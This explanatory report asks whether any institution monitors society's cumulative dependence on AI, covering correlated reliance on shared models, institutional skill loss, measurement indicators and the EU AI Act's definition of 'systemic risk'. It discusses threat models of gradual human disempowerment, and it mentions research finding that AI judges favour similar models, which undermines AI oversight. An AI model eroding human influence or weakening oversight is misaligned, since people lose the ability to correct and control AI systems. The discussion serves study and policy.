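# Is any institution mandated to monitor society's cumulative dependence on AI?

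## What is cumulative AI dependence, and what would a mandate to monitor it require?

Cumulative AI dependence is a society's total reliance on artificial intelligence (AI), including how hard it would be for the society to function without it. It grows when many people, firms and public bodies hand work and decisions to AI systems, often the same few, and give up the staff, skills or procedures they used before. A hospital that adopts an AI tool for writing discharge letters adds a little to the total. It adds more once it no longer employs anyone who could write the letters unaided, and still more if most other hospitals in the country use the same tool.

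Governments already ask public bodies to monitor totals of this kind. Central banks track debt across a whole economy, and environment agencies track pollution along a whole river, because no single borrower or factory operator can see the total. Whether any institution has a mandate to do the same for AI depends on what it would have to monitor and what counts as a mandate. Strictly, a mandate is a task that a law or founding decision gives to a body, with a defined subject, scope and powers.

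### What there is to watch

Delegation means handing a task or decision that people used to carry out to an AI system. Its extent across an economy depends on how many tasks have been handed over, in how many trades, and how much people still decide. Extensive delegation is not necessarily a problem, because a firm that could take the work back next month depends on AI rather little. A monitor would therefore have to track both how much work has been handed over and how hard it would be to take back.

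Correlated reliance occurs when many organisations depend on the same model or provider, so that one fault affects all of them at once. It arises because most AI products use a foundation model, a large, broadly trained model that other companies build on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by a large group of experts, describes how a small number of these models, mostly from the US and China, support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields.

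Human influence is the degree to which people's choices, work and consent still shape what economies, states and cultures do. It can fall even if every AI system works as intended and no provider has an outage. An economy could spread its work over hundreds of unrelated models, with almost no correlated reliance, and still leave people with little influence.

In European politics, "dependence" in AI usually means reliance on foreign suppliers rather than society's cumulative dependence on AI itself. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's lawmakers on behalf of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, warned on 29 September 2026 that the EU's drive to expand its cloud and AI capacity could leave Europe even more dependent on foreign technology companies. To avoid this, it wants funding and public procurement to support European providers. EESC's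 *Overcoming digital dependencies protects workers' rights and data*, an opinion scheduled for the committee's October 2026 plenary session, also starts from US and Asian corporations' control over digital infrastructure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market.

A society could end its dependence on foreign suppliers and remain just as dependent on AI. If every European ministry and bank moved from American models to a single French one, supplier dependence would fall, delegation would stay the same, and correlated reliance would probably rise. The two concerns overlap because the Commission worries about decisions abroad that interrupt service, and an interruption does more harm where fewer people can do the work by other means. But a government can learn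 from market shares by nationality only who could cut off the service, and very little about the effects of losing it.

### A thousand organisations and one model

To see what sharing a model changes, suppose 1,000 organisations each rely on AI for a daily task, and each has a 1% chance of its AI failing on any given day.

If every organisation runs its own system and the systems fail independently, the expected number of failures per day is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, and a day with more than 20 failures occurs roughly once every two years. The chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is effectively zero (0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰).

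If all 1,000 instead use one model, with the same 1% chance of failing on a given day, its failures affect all of them at once. The expected number of failures per day is still 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, but the chance that all 1,000 fail together rises to 1%, or three to four days a year on average.

| Arrangement | Expected failures per day | Chance that nobody fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
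| 1,000 independent systems | 10 | 0.004% | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |
| Four independent models, 250 users each | 10 | 96.1% | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared model | 10 | 99% | 1% |

Spreading the organisations over four models makes outages more frequent, with at least one group of 250 losing its service on about 14 days a year, but all four groups almost never lose service at once.

A single organisation cannot tell which of the three arrangements it is in. In each, it has one bad day in a hundred, and its own records don't show whether 999 others had theirs on the same day. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on AI in the UK's operational resilience rules, describes a shared dependency that firms "cannot see from their own vantage point" and cannot reduce through their own controls. Each firm is reasonable to choose the best available model, and the weakness appears only when the firms' choices are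 considered together.

The row for four models also assumes that the models fail independently, but there are reasons to doubt this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. They may also share data centres, networks or cloud services.

On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours of each other. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) noted that morning that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected.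 No public information has confirmed a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* adds that the public status pages of Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare showed no major incident at the time, which leaves either coincidence or a dependency that public status pages do not reflect.

If each of three providers has some trouble on one day in ten, all three will have trouble on the same day about once every three years by chance alone. An investigator would need the providers' internal records to distinguish such a coincidence from a shared weakness.

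Insurers have an interest in getting these distinctions right because they would pay for the losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, describes a provider shared by many firms as a single point of failure. It uses "correlation" more narrowly, for one outside event that raises losses across otherwise independent deployments, and "systemic risk" for problems that arise when different firms' agents interact. (The EU's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a separate legal meaning.) The paper also identifies two factors that reduce the danger. Customers of one provider may run different models, some fast and light and others slower, and developers rebuild large parts of their software every few months, which gives hidden faults less time to accumulate. Real exposure therefore lies somewhere between the rows of the table, though outsiders have little way of telling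 where.

### Why the total can grow unseen

The harm from an outage depends on whether people can do the work in the meantime. Šucha's June 2026 essay, *AI’s Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, describes how an institution can lose that ability without noticing.

Institutions adopt AI to raise productivity. In a UK government trial with 20,000 civil servants, an AI assistant saved each of them around 26 minutes a day. But once the same output needs fewer people, institutions cut posts to save money, starting with junior ones because AI most easily matches junior work. In those posts, staff learn from more experienced colleagues how to judge which precedent fits an unusual case or which line in a budget hides a problem. Briefings and rulings still come out on time, but after some years the institutions can produce them only with AI, and they employ too few people who could recognise when a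 confidently worded, well-formatted answer is wrong.

No one is accountable for this loss. The manager who automates a team meets a budget target, and the executive who approves it improves the quarter's results. No one's objectives include whether the institution could still function without the system in five years. Šucha contrasts this with individuals, who can notice that they rely too heavily on a tool and stop. In an institution, the same reliance appears as a saving, and the usual measures, such as throughput and service levels, all track output, "the one thing AI reliably sustains". He cites aviation as a sector that has learned this lesson, since it keeps its pilots flying by hand.

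*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about replacing workers with AI more generally. It argues that visible savings hide a loss of human capability, and that the loss of junior posts threatens the supply of future experts. It treats the result as a debt that falls due when a society "no longer knows how to sustain what it still depends on".

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for the time saved, which the UK trial measured, than for the decay. Confirming the decay would require testing the same staff with and without the system over several years, which Šucha proposes as the basis of a dependency index. He also thinks some kinds of delegation do more damage than others. He considers AI safe for screening sources and for forecasts that are checked against reality every day, but unsafe for drafting the options in a minister's brief,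 where the wording shapes what seems politically possible and no later fact shows that it was wrong. A monitor that counted only hours of AI use could therefore give most weight to the harmless uses.

Regulators do not have a much better view than the institutions themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they find it difficult to track all of a model's applications because one model serves so many sectors. The EU's AI Act assesses systems one at a time. Šucha considers this reasonable for the harm that a single system can do, but thinks it misses the combined harm of dozens of unremarkable systems. He notes that environmental policy now measures the total load of a pollutant instead of testing each source in isolation.

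### If institutions no longer need people

The worry so far has been about what institutions can still do, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask whose interests those institutions would serve.

The paper's argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people today, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But the systems also serve people because they cannot run without human labour and thought, a dependence that is easy to overlook because, in the paper's words, "we have never seen its absence". States needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Similarly, about 60% of US economic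 output pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so firms mostly serve people who earn their money by working.

If AI takes over the work, the loop weakens. Money no longer flows mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar revenues and can be less responsive to its population. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence step by step through ordinary AI adoption, without a sudden takeover or any AI system seeking power.

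Competition could lead people to let this happen. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose out to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and distributes the proceeds, citizens keep an income, but they rely on the state for it while the state no longer depends on them.

Rising prosperity could hide a loss of human influence over the economy. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks, so output and consumption would look healthy throughout. In the extreme case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain even necessities because AI-driven activity outbids them for land, energy and materials. Influence may also start to decline well before AI replaces anyone outright.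 *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what their human members value, human influence declines even though those members still have their jobs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August, argues that this drift is far too smooth. Every feedback in the scenario reinforces the loss of influence, but societies usually push back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over the use of AI, and the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because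 the US, the EU and China have very different institutions and are adopting AI at different speeds. He expects societies to follow different paths, some of which may end in disempowerment and others in backlash, legal limits or open conflict. The "social singularity" of his title is the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops.

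Kulveit and colleagues do give resistance some attention in their gradual account. They argue that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest, and that competition removes those who hold back. Jedlička replies that they treat conflict only in passing, but he concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for an extended period before unrest interrupts them. Dependence would continue to build up during that period.

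Other sceptics dispute the mechanism itself. They argue that if people own AI systems that do what their owners want, people can live on returns from capital and continue to direct the economy. They see the real dangers as AI that does not obey and ownership concentrated among very few people. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, is sceptical too, but grants that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete.

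Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a path with three steps: people transfer important authority to AI, their ability to shape events erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Settling the dispute would require separate evidence for each step. Delegation alone does not establish the outcome, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

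By that standard, defenders of the hypothesis would have to show that institutions that need people less also come to serve them less, and that this change is hard to undo. Rentier states offer suggestive evidence, but a country that lives on oil differs from one that has long lived on its citizens' taxes and then stops needing them. Critics such as Jedlička would have to show that resistance is strong enough to alter the change, and that it comes before institutions lose the staff and skills they would need to go back. He does not settle under what conditions his mechanisms become decisive.

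Both sides would need much the same records, kept over many years, of what people have handed over to AI, who still decides, and what it would take to go back. The critique adds another reason to collect them. Jedlička argues that people respond to their interpretation of events, so whether AI actually caused a round of lay-offs matters less than what the public blames for it. Without reliable public records, people may resist too late or resist the wrong thing.

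### Four questions for any candidate

Many bodies take an interest in these matters, but one that studies dependence on its own initiative is free to stop. A body should meet four conditions to count as having a mandate to monitor dependence.

1. Subject: does the body have dependence on AI as its subject? The law or decision behind it should name dependence, or something that plainly includes it, as a thing to watch. The safety of individual products, competition and foreign supply are different subjects, even if work on them touches on dependence from time to time.

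2. Reach: does its remit extend across all sectors? A regulator responsible for 50 of the 1,000 organisations in the example would see 50 failures on the day the shared model went down. It would have no means of knowing about the other 950.

3. Data: does it have the power to get the data it needs? Providers know who uses their models and how much. Customers know what work they have handed over and whether anyone on the staff could still do it. A monitor needs both, and after the September outages public status pages could not even establish whether three failures had one cause.

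4. Duty: does it have to report regularly, or to act on what it finds? Accumulation only becomes visible in a series of measurements, so a single study is not enough, however good it is. A body that is merely free to report may also fall silent when its budget or leadership changes.

Different bodies could meet different conditions. For instance, a statistical office might have the power to collect the data, and a ministry the duty to report. The test then applies to the bodies taken together, and some law or decision must still oblige someone to combine their work into an assessment of cumulative dependence.

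## Can cumulative AI dependence be measured?

Cumulative AI dependence can be measured in part. Statistical offices count the firms that use AI, AI companies analyse how customers use their models, and researchers have proposed ways to track which decisions people still make themselves and what they could still do without AI. Nobody combines the results into one figure, which would be hard because they come in different units: firms, conversations, test scores and market shares.

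### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose the broadest list of indicators, intended to detect gradual disempowerment while people can still respond to it. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP alongside labour's, counting it separately from both labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

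Companies record who decided what in approval logs and board minutes, but no statistical office collects these records. The nearest official figure comes from a survey of small and medium-sized firms that the European Commission published in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42% of the firms use AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers assign tasks, plan shifts or assess staff. Most said that people still make the decisions, and the survey put full automation at 2%.

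That figure leaves out the largest firms, and it depends on what counts as a human decision. A loan officer who accepts 995 of every 1,000 AI recommendations is formally the decision-maker in all 1,000 cases. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the officer evaluated the recommendations or simply deferred to them, since the system may have been right 995 times. An auditor would learn more by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many the officer catches.

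Unsupervised spending is difficult to define for a similar reason. Banks and payment companies record the amount and the account holder, but not whether a person or an AI agent chose the purchase. Supervision is also a matter of degree. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the AI developer's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In such a firm, a person could have checked almost any purchase but probably did not check most of them.

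For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much widely consumed content is created by people and how much by AI. Online platforms hold the audience figures, which matter because a million pages that nobody reads have less influence than one popular series. But the platforms often lack reliable information on the content's origin. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) suggest looking for AI output in online content, which they think watermarks and provenance records would make easier. Neither would settle how to classify an article that a journalist outlined, an AI system drafted and an editor rewrote.

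The political indicator is the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand the law without help. It has the best data of the four because statutes are public, and a researcher could count cross-references and sentence lengths going back decades. But its link to AI is the weakest, because legislatures wrote complex tax codes long before language models existed. An AI system could also draft short, readable laws with no real input from citizens or members of parliament. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also track the use of AI in courts, policy-making and security services, where governments hold the records and keep many of them secret.

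They acknowledge that there is no external reference point for how well an economy or a state serves people. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and how much loss of influence is critical. Even if a precise indicator showed that AI made 30% of major corporate decisions next year, people would still disagree about what that meant.

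### Testing people without the system

Šucha's proposed dependency index is narrower, and an institution could start on it next month. The institution would regularly test its staff with and without AI and track the gap between the scores.

Suppose a benefits agency has to decide 500 claims a day. Each year it takes old claims whose correct outcome it knows, and gives every caseworker 25 to decide with the AI system and 25 without it. Between one year's test and the next, the agency lets ten caseworkers go.

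| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions with AI | 92% | 92% |
| Correct decisions without AI | 80% | 68% |
| Gap | 12 points | 24 points |
| Caseworkers | 40 | 30 |
| Claims the agency can decide per day with AI | 500 | 500 |
| Claims it can decide per day without AI | 400 | 240 |
| Of these, correct | 320 | 163 |

The agency's usual reports would show no change, with 500 claims handled a day and 92% of them correct. But the gap between assisted and unassisted scores has doubled, because the unassisted score has fallen twelve points. With around a thousand test decisions a year, chance alone would rarely move that score by more than about four points, so the fall needs another explanation.

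The last two rows show losses beyond the gap. Caseworkers who have lost practice are slower as well as less accurate, and the agency has fewer caseworkers. If the system failed in year 2, the agency could make about half as many correct decisions per day as it could have made a year earlier. An index of individual performance would miss much of this loss because it would not include the ten people who left.

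The gap alone can also mislead. If a better model raised the assisted score to 98% while the unassisted score stayed at 80%, the gap would widen from 12 points to 18 even though nobody had lost any skill. If both scores fell by ten points, the gap would not change. An agency should therefore publish both scores, the number of staff and the time they took.

A harder problem is that the test needs right answers, so the index is easiest to calculate for tasks like benefit claims, which mostly have them and which worry Šucha least. He considers it unsafe to delegate the options in a minister's brief, which have no right answers. Senior officials could grade assisted and unassisted briefs without knowing which was which, but their own use of AI may have changed the standards they judge by.

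Testing also affects the skills it measures, because staff who know they will have to work unaided every spring have a reason to stay in practice. This benefits the agency, but institutions willing to be tested will probably look better than the rest, which makes it harder for a monitor to estimate how fast skills decay elsewhere. There is also no obvious way to combine 24 points at a benefits agency with 10 points at a hospital into a national total.

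### What adoption surveys count

Official statistics have much wider coverage, but they measure something different, which is whether businesses use AI. Statisticians in the US, the EU and the UK all survey businesses about this.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their AI use every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million employer businesses outside farming, split into six panels so that each business is surveyed once every 12 weeks. When the Bureau added detailed AI questions in the winter of 2025–26, around 10% responded, giving about 117,000 responses. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, includes a table of the results in which the share of businesses using AI rises from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026. The Census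 Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a consistent range of 17% to 20% for December to May.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, measures AI use among enterprises with at least ten employees. In 2025, 20.0% of them used AI, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to the official portal data.europa.eu. Rates varied widely by country, with 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The 2025 figures were soon out of date. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* reports that Finland's rate was 55% by spring 2026, compared with 37.8% in the Eurostat survey.

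The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, up from 12% in September 2023.

These numbers are sensitive to whom the statisticians ask and how. ONS sets its own result beside others for the UK:

| Who was counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Businesses with ten or more employees that report using an AI technology | 35% |
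| Workers who report using AI, in research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | 36% |
| Employees who use AI for work or education | 55% |
| Firms whose senior executives report any use of AI | 71% |

The highest figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. ONS suggests that executives take a broad view of the whole firm, while lower estimates reflect use in particular functions or by particular workers. US figures diverge in the same way. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025 in which about 18% of firms but 41% of workers used AI. Some of those workers presumably use it without their employer's knowledge. Weighting US firms by number of employees also raises the estimate of AI use, from 18% to 32% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

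Changes in survey wording also make it harder to track accumulation over years. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about using AI "in producing goods or services"; it then began asking about AI in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share of firms with at least 250 employees reporting AI use was around 12% in September 2025 and around 30% by February 2026, but these figures aren't comparable because the wording changed between them. In October 2026, the Bureau changed the question again to follow an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The overall share barely moved, from 24.6% before the change to 24.2% just after it.

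Even a perfect survey of AI adoption would not measure dependence. An accountancy firm where all 40 employees use AI to tidy up their emails would report using AI, and so would a freight company that prepares its customs declarations with a single AI system and has dismissed the clerks who used to do it. If the survey asked what share of staff use AI, the accountancy firm would look far more dependent. But if both firms lost their AI services tomorrow, the accountants' emails would only be less polished, while the freight company's lorries would be held at the border because it no longer has clerks to prepare the declarations.

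Dependence on AI can also keep growing after nearly every firm has adopted it. In Finland, 96% of enterprises in the most AI-intensive industries, such as publishing and ICT services, already use AI, so the adoption rate in those industries can hardly rise further, even if firms hand over much more work to AI.

ONS has begun to ask businesses how extensively they use AI, not just whether they use it. Of those that do, only 10% say they use it extensively, and 15% say more than half of their employees use it in their daily work. Larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure, which could be a problem for a monitor that relied on their reports. In the US, Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI do so solely to "augment" tasks, meaning it helps staff with work they still do. This suggests that delegation was still limited last winter, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skills,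 which only testing staff without AI would reveal.

Staff numbers are perhaps the best available clue to lost capacity, and surveys have so far found little change in them from AI. Among UK businesses that use AI to improve operations, 63% told ONS that it had not changed their headcount, 6% reported a decrease and 1% an increase. In the US, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found AI-related decreases in only 2% of firms, although they were more common where firms used AI in more functions. But headcount is a coarse measure of the skills a company retains, because it can keep its total steady for years while it stops training beginners. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, where people described few layoffs but less hiring.

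### What AI companies can see

AI companies can observe their customers' use of AI directly instead of asking about it. Anthropic's Economic Index reports how people use Claude, broken down by US state and by hundreds of occupations, and separates use that augments a person's work from use that automates it. This is closer to observing delegation as it happens than any official survey gets.

Anthropic's data covers only its own customers. If a law firm moved its work from Claude to a competitor, its use would disappear from the data, but it would be just as dependent on AI. The conversations also don't show what users could have done alone. A programmer who has Claude write a test may be saving ten minutes on something she could easily do herself, while a shopkeeper who has it write the same test could never have written it. The shopkeeper is more dependent on the model, even though strictly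 speaking only the programmer has delegated anything.

To learn about skills, Anthropic has to go back to asking people. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) describes a June report in which 93% of Claude conversations produced useful outcomes and heavy users were optimistic about their jobs, though there were also concerns about skill erosion. These concerns are worth recording, but users may overestimate or underestimate their own decline. Anthropic also decides what to measure and when to stop publishing.

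Governments could ask for more data than companies choose to release. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting the volume of AI use by sector, sorted by the industry codes that statistical offices already use. This would reveal a sudden concentration in hospitals or power companies, which could be a sign of over-reliance. They also suggest collecting the number of minutes per month that each model is unavailable, as the UK's financial regulator does for payment services.

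Different companies hold different parts of this information. The company that hosts a model knows how much it is used. The developer of an application knows what people use it for, but may have promised to keep that confidential. When an organisation downloads an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, and runs it on its own machines, no outside company can see how much it is used or for what. Companies regard such figures as commercially sensitive, and whether a public body can compel them to hand the figures over is a separate legal question.

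### Shared providers and shared mistakes

Data on volumes would also allow a monitor to estimate correlated reliance. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one provider's market share in per cent. A single provider with the whole market gives an index of 100² = 10,000, four equal providers give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a thousand equal providers give 10. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two customers picked at random have the same provider, which is 25% with four equal providers.

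Measured concentration depends on where in the supply chain one measures. Imagine ten AI products for hospitals, each from a different company with a tenth of the market. The HHI is 10 × 10² = 1,000, which suggests a healthy market. But six of the products run on one foundation model, and the other four are split evenly between two more. Measured by model, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the HHI is 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400. Two randomly chosen hospitals have a 44% chance of relying on the same model, though only a 10% chance of using the same product. Hospital purchasing records list the product, so a monitor would need information from the product's developer or the model's host to identify the model behind it.

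The index has two other limitations. Market shares are the same whether customers would barely notice an outage or could not work at all, so HHI has to be read together with a measure of how much customers rely on the service. HHI also treats any two models as completely different.

Researchers have tested this last assumption by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues evaluated more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and on a task of screening job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar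 mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

A comparison of this kind has to allow for accuracy, since two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions because they are right. Goel and colleagues corrected for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

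This matters to any organisation that uses one model to check another. If each model is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and the second model is right in nine out of ten cases that the first gets wrong. If half of their errors coincide, both are wrong in 5% of cases, and the second model is also wrong in half of the cases that the first gets wrong. Switching from one provider to two would lower the HHI equally in both situations.

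These experiments support the view that a count of providers overstates diversity, at least where the danger is a wrong answer. They have little bearing on outages, where the risk comes from shared data centres and networks. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier, and answering set questions differs from the long, open-ended tasks that agents now carry out. The tests would have to be repeated on current models every year to show whether models' errors are still converging. The method is cheap and requires little beyond access to the models, so it is among the easiest of the measures discussed here to turn into a regular series.

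### Whether the work could go back

None of these surveys, indices and usage reports measures whether an organisation could take back the work it has delegated to AI, or how difficult that would be. Even Šucha's index covers only what staff could do on the day of the test. Two agencies might both score 68% without AI, but one still runs a training course and has former caseworkers in other departments, while the other has closed its course and deleted the manuals. The first might be back at 80% in six months, whereas the second might need five years.

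A statistical office could ask organisations how many weeks they would need to restore service without their main AI system if it stopped permanently. The answers would be guesses, and probably optimistic ones, given that many large firms are unsure how widely they use AI. A drill would be more reliable. An organisation could run one office without AI for a month and record the backlog and errors, how quickly they shrink as people regain practice, and which tasks nobody remembers how to do.

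Adding up such answers would still not measure society's overall position, which the UN's scientific panel on AI also found to be unmeasured. Suppose each of 1,000 organisations reported that it would need to hire ten experienced people to take its work back, and that it could find them within three months. Together they would need 10,000 people. If only 2,000 people with the right experience were available, only 200 organisations could take their work back, even though none had given a false answer. The number of such people depends on how many beginners were hired and trained years earlier, so the reduced hiring that Anthropic's interviewees describe may matter more for reversibility than the small number of layoffs.

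## What does the EU AI Act mean by "systemic risk"?

In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced AI models. This differs from structural risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and dependencies, rather than from any single faulty system or malicious user. A country that could no longer run its hospitals without AI would face a structural risk even if every model worked perfectly. The Act classifies models mainly by capability, so a model that hardly anyone uses can still carry the "systemic risk" label.

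The "systemic risk" category was a late addition to the Act. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 based its rules on an AI system's purpose, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that this kind of AI became one of the most controversial topics in the negotiations, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The final law has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Stricter rules apply to those "with systemic risk".

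Some people were already using "systemic risk" to mean something closer to structural risk. Gstrein and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Maham and Küspert that included the centralisation of power in a few companies and the disruption of society among "systemic risks". The lawmakers instead chose a definition based on the model.

### The definition, clause by clause

Point 65 of *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain.

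High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a model that met this standard two years ago may not meet it today. A systemic risk must also be "specific to" these capabilities, which narrows the category further. The risk of a model guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon would meet this condition if only the best models could do it. It is harder to fit in the risk of a chatbot reproducing gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, because much weaker chatbots do the same.

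The significant impact can come from the models' reach, which the Act does not define, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", so the Commission need not wait for harm to occur. In either case, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. On the wording of Article 3, wide use can make a risk from those capabilities large enough to count, but it does not create a systemic risk by itself.

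Recital 111, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce the Act and explain its aims, makes this less clear. It first attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", but then says a model should also count as posing them if it has a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Under that wording, a mediocre model with enough users would qualify. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but recitals cannot override the articles, so it is debatable how much reach counts without high capabilities.

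The value chain runs from the company that develops a model, through companies that build products on it, to the organisations and people who use those products. A fault in a model used in six hospital products can reach every hospital that bought one of them. This part of the definition comes closest to correlated reliance because it describes one source affecting many organisations. But it covers how far a harm can spread, not how well the hospitals would manage without the model.

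### How a model enters the category

Most models in the systemic-risk category are there because of the amount of computation used to train them. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, regardless of how fast the computers performed them.

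Engineers often estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. But under Recital 111, computation used to produce synthetic training data also counts, as does computation used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model after its main run. If these add 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

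Article 52 then gives the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a model, two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model crosses the threshold or when the provider learns that it will. This can be before training has finished. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission added detail to the procedure in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider has to base such a challenge on the model's capabilities. Having few customers would therefore probably not be enough. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

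Training computation only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and a model trained with less can qualify if tests show that it matches the most advanced models. How to test for this is still a research problem. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, proposes running models through a varied set of existing benchmarks and using principal components analysis, a statistical technique, to condense the results into a few underlying measures of capability.

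The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to take into account:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used for training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
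- its benchmark results, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- its number of registered end-users

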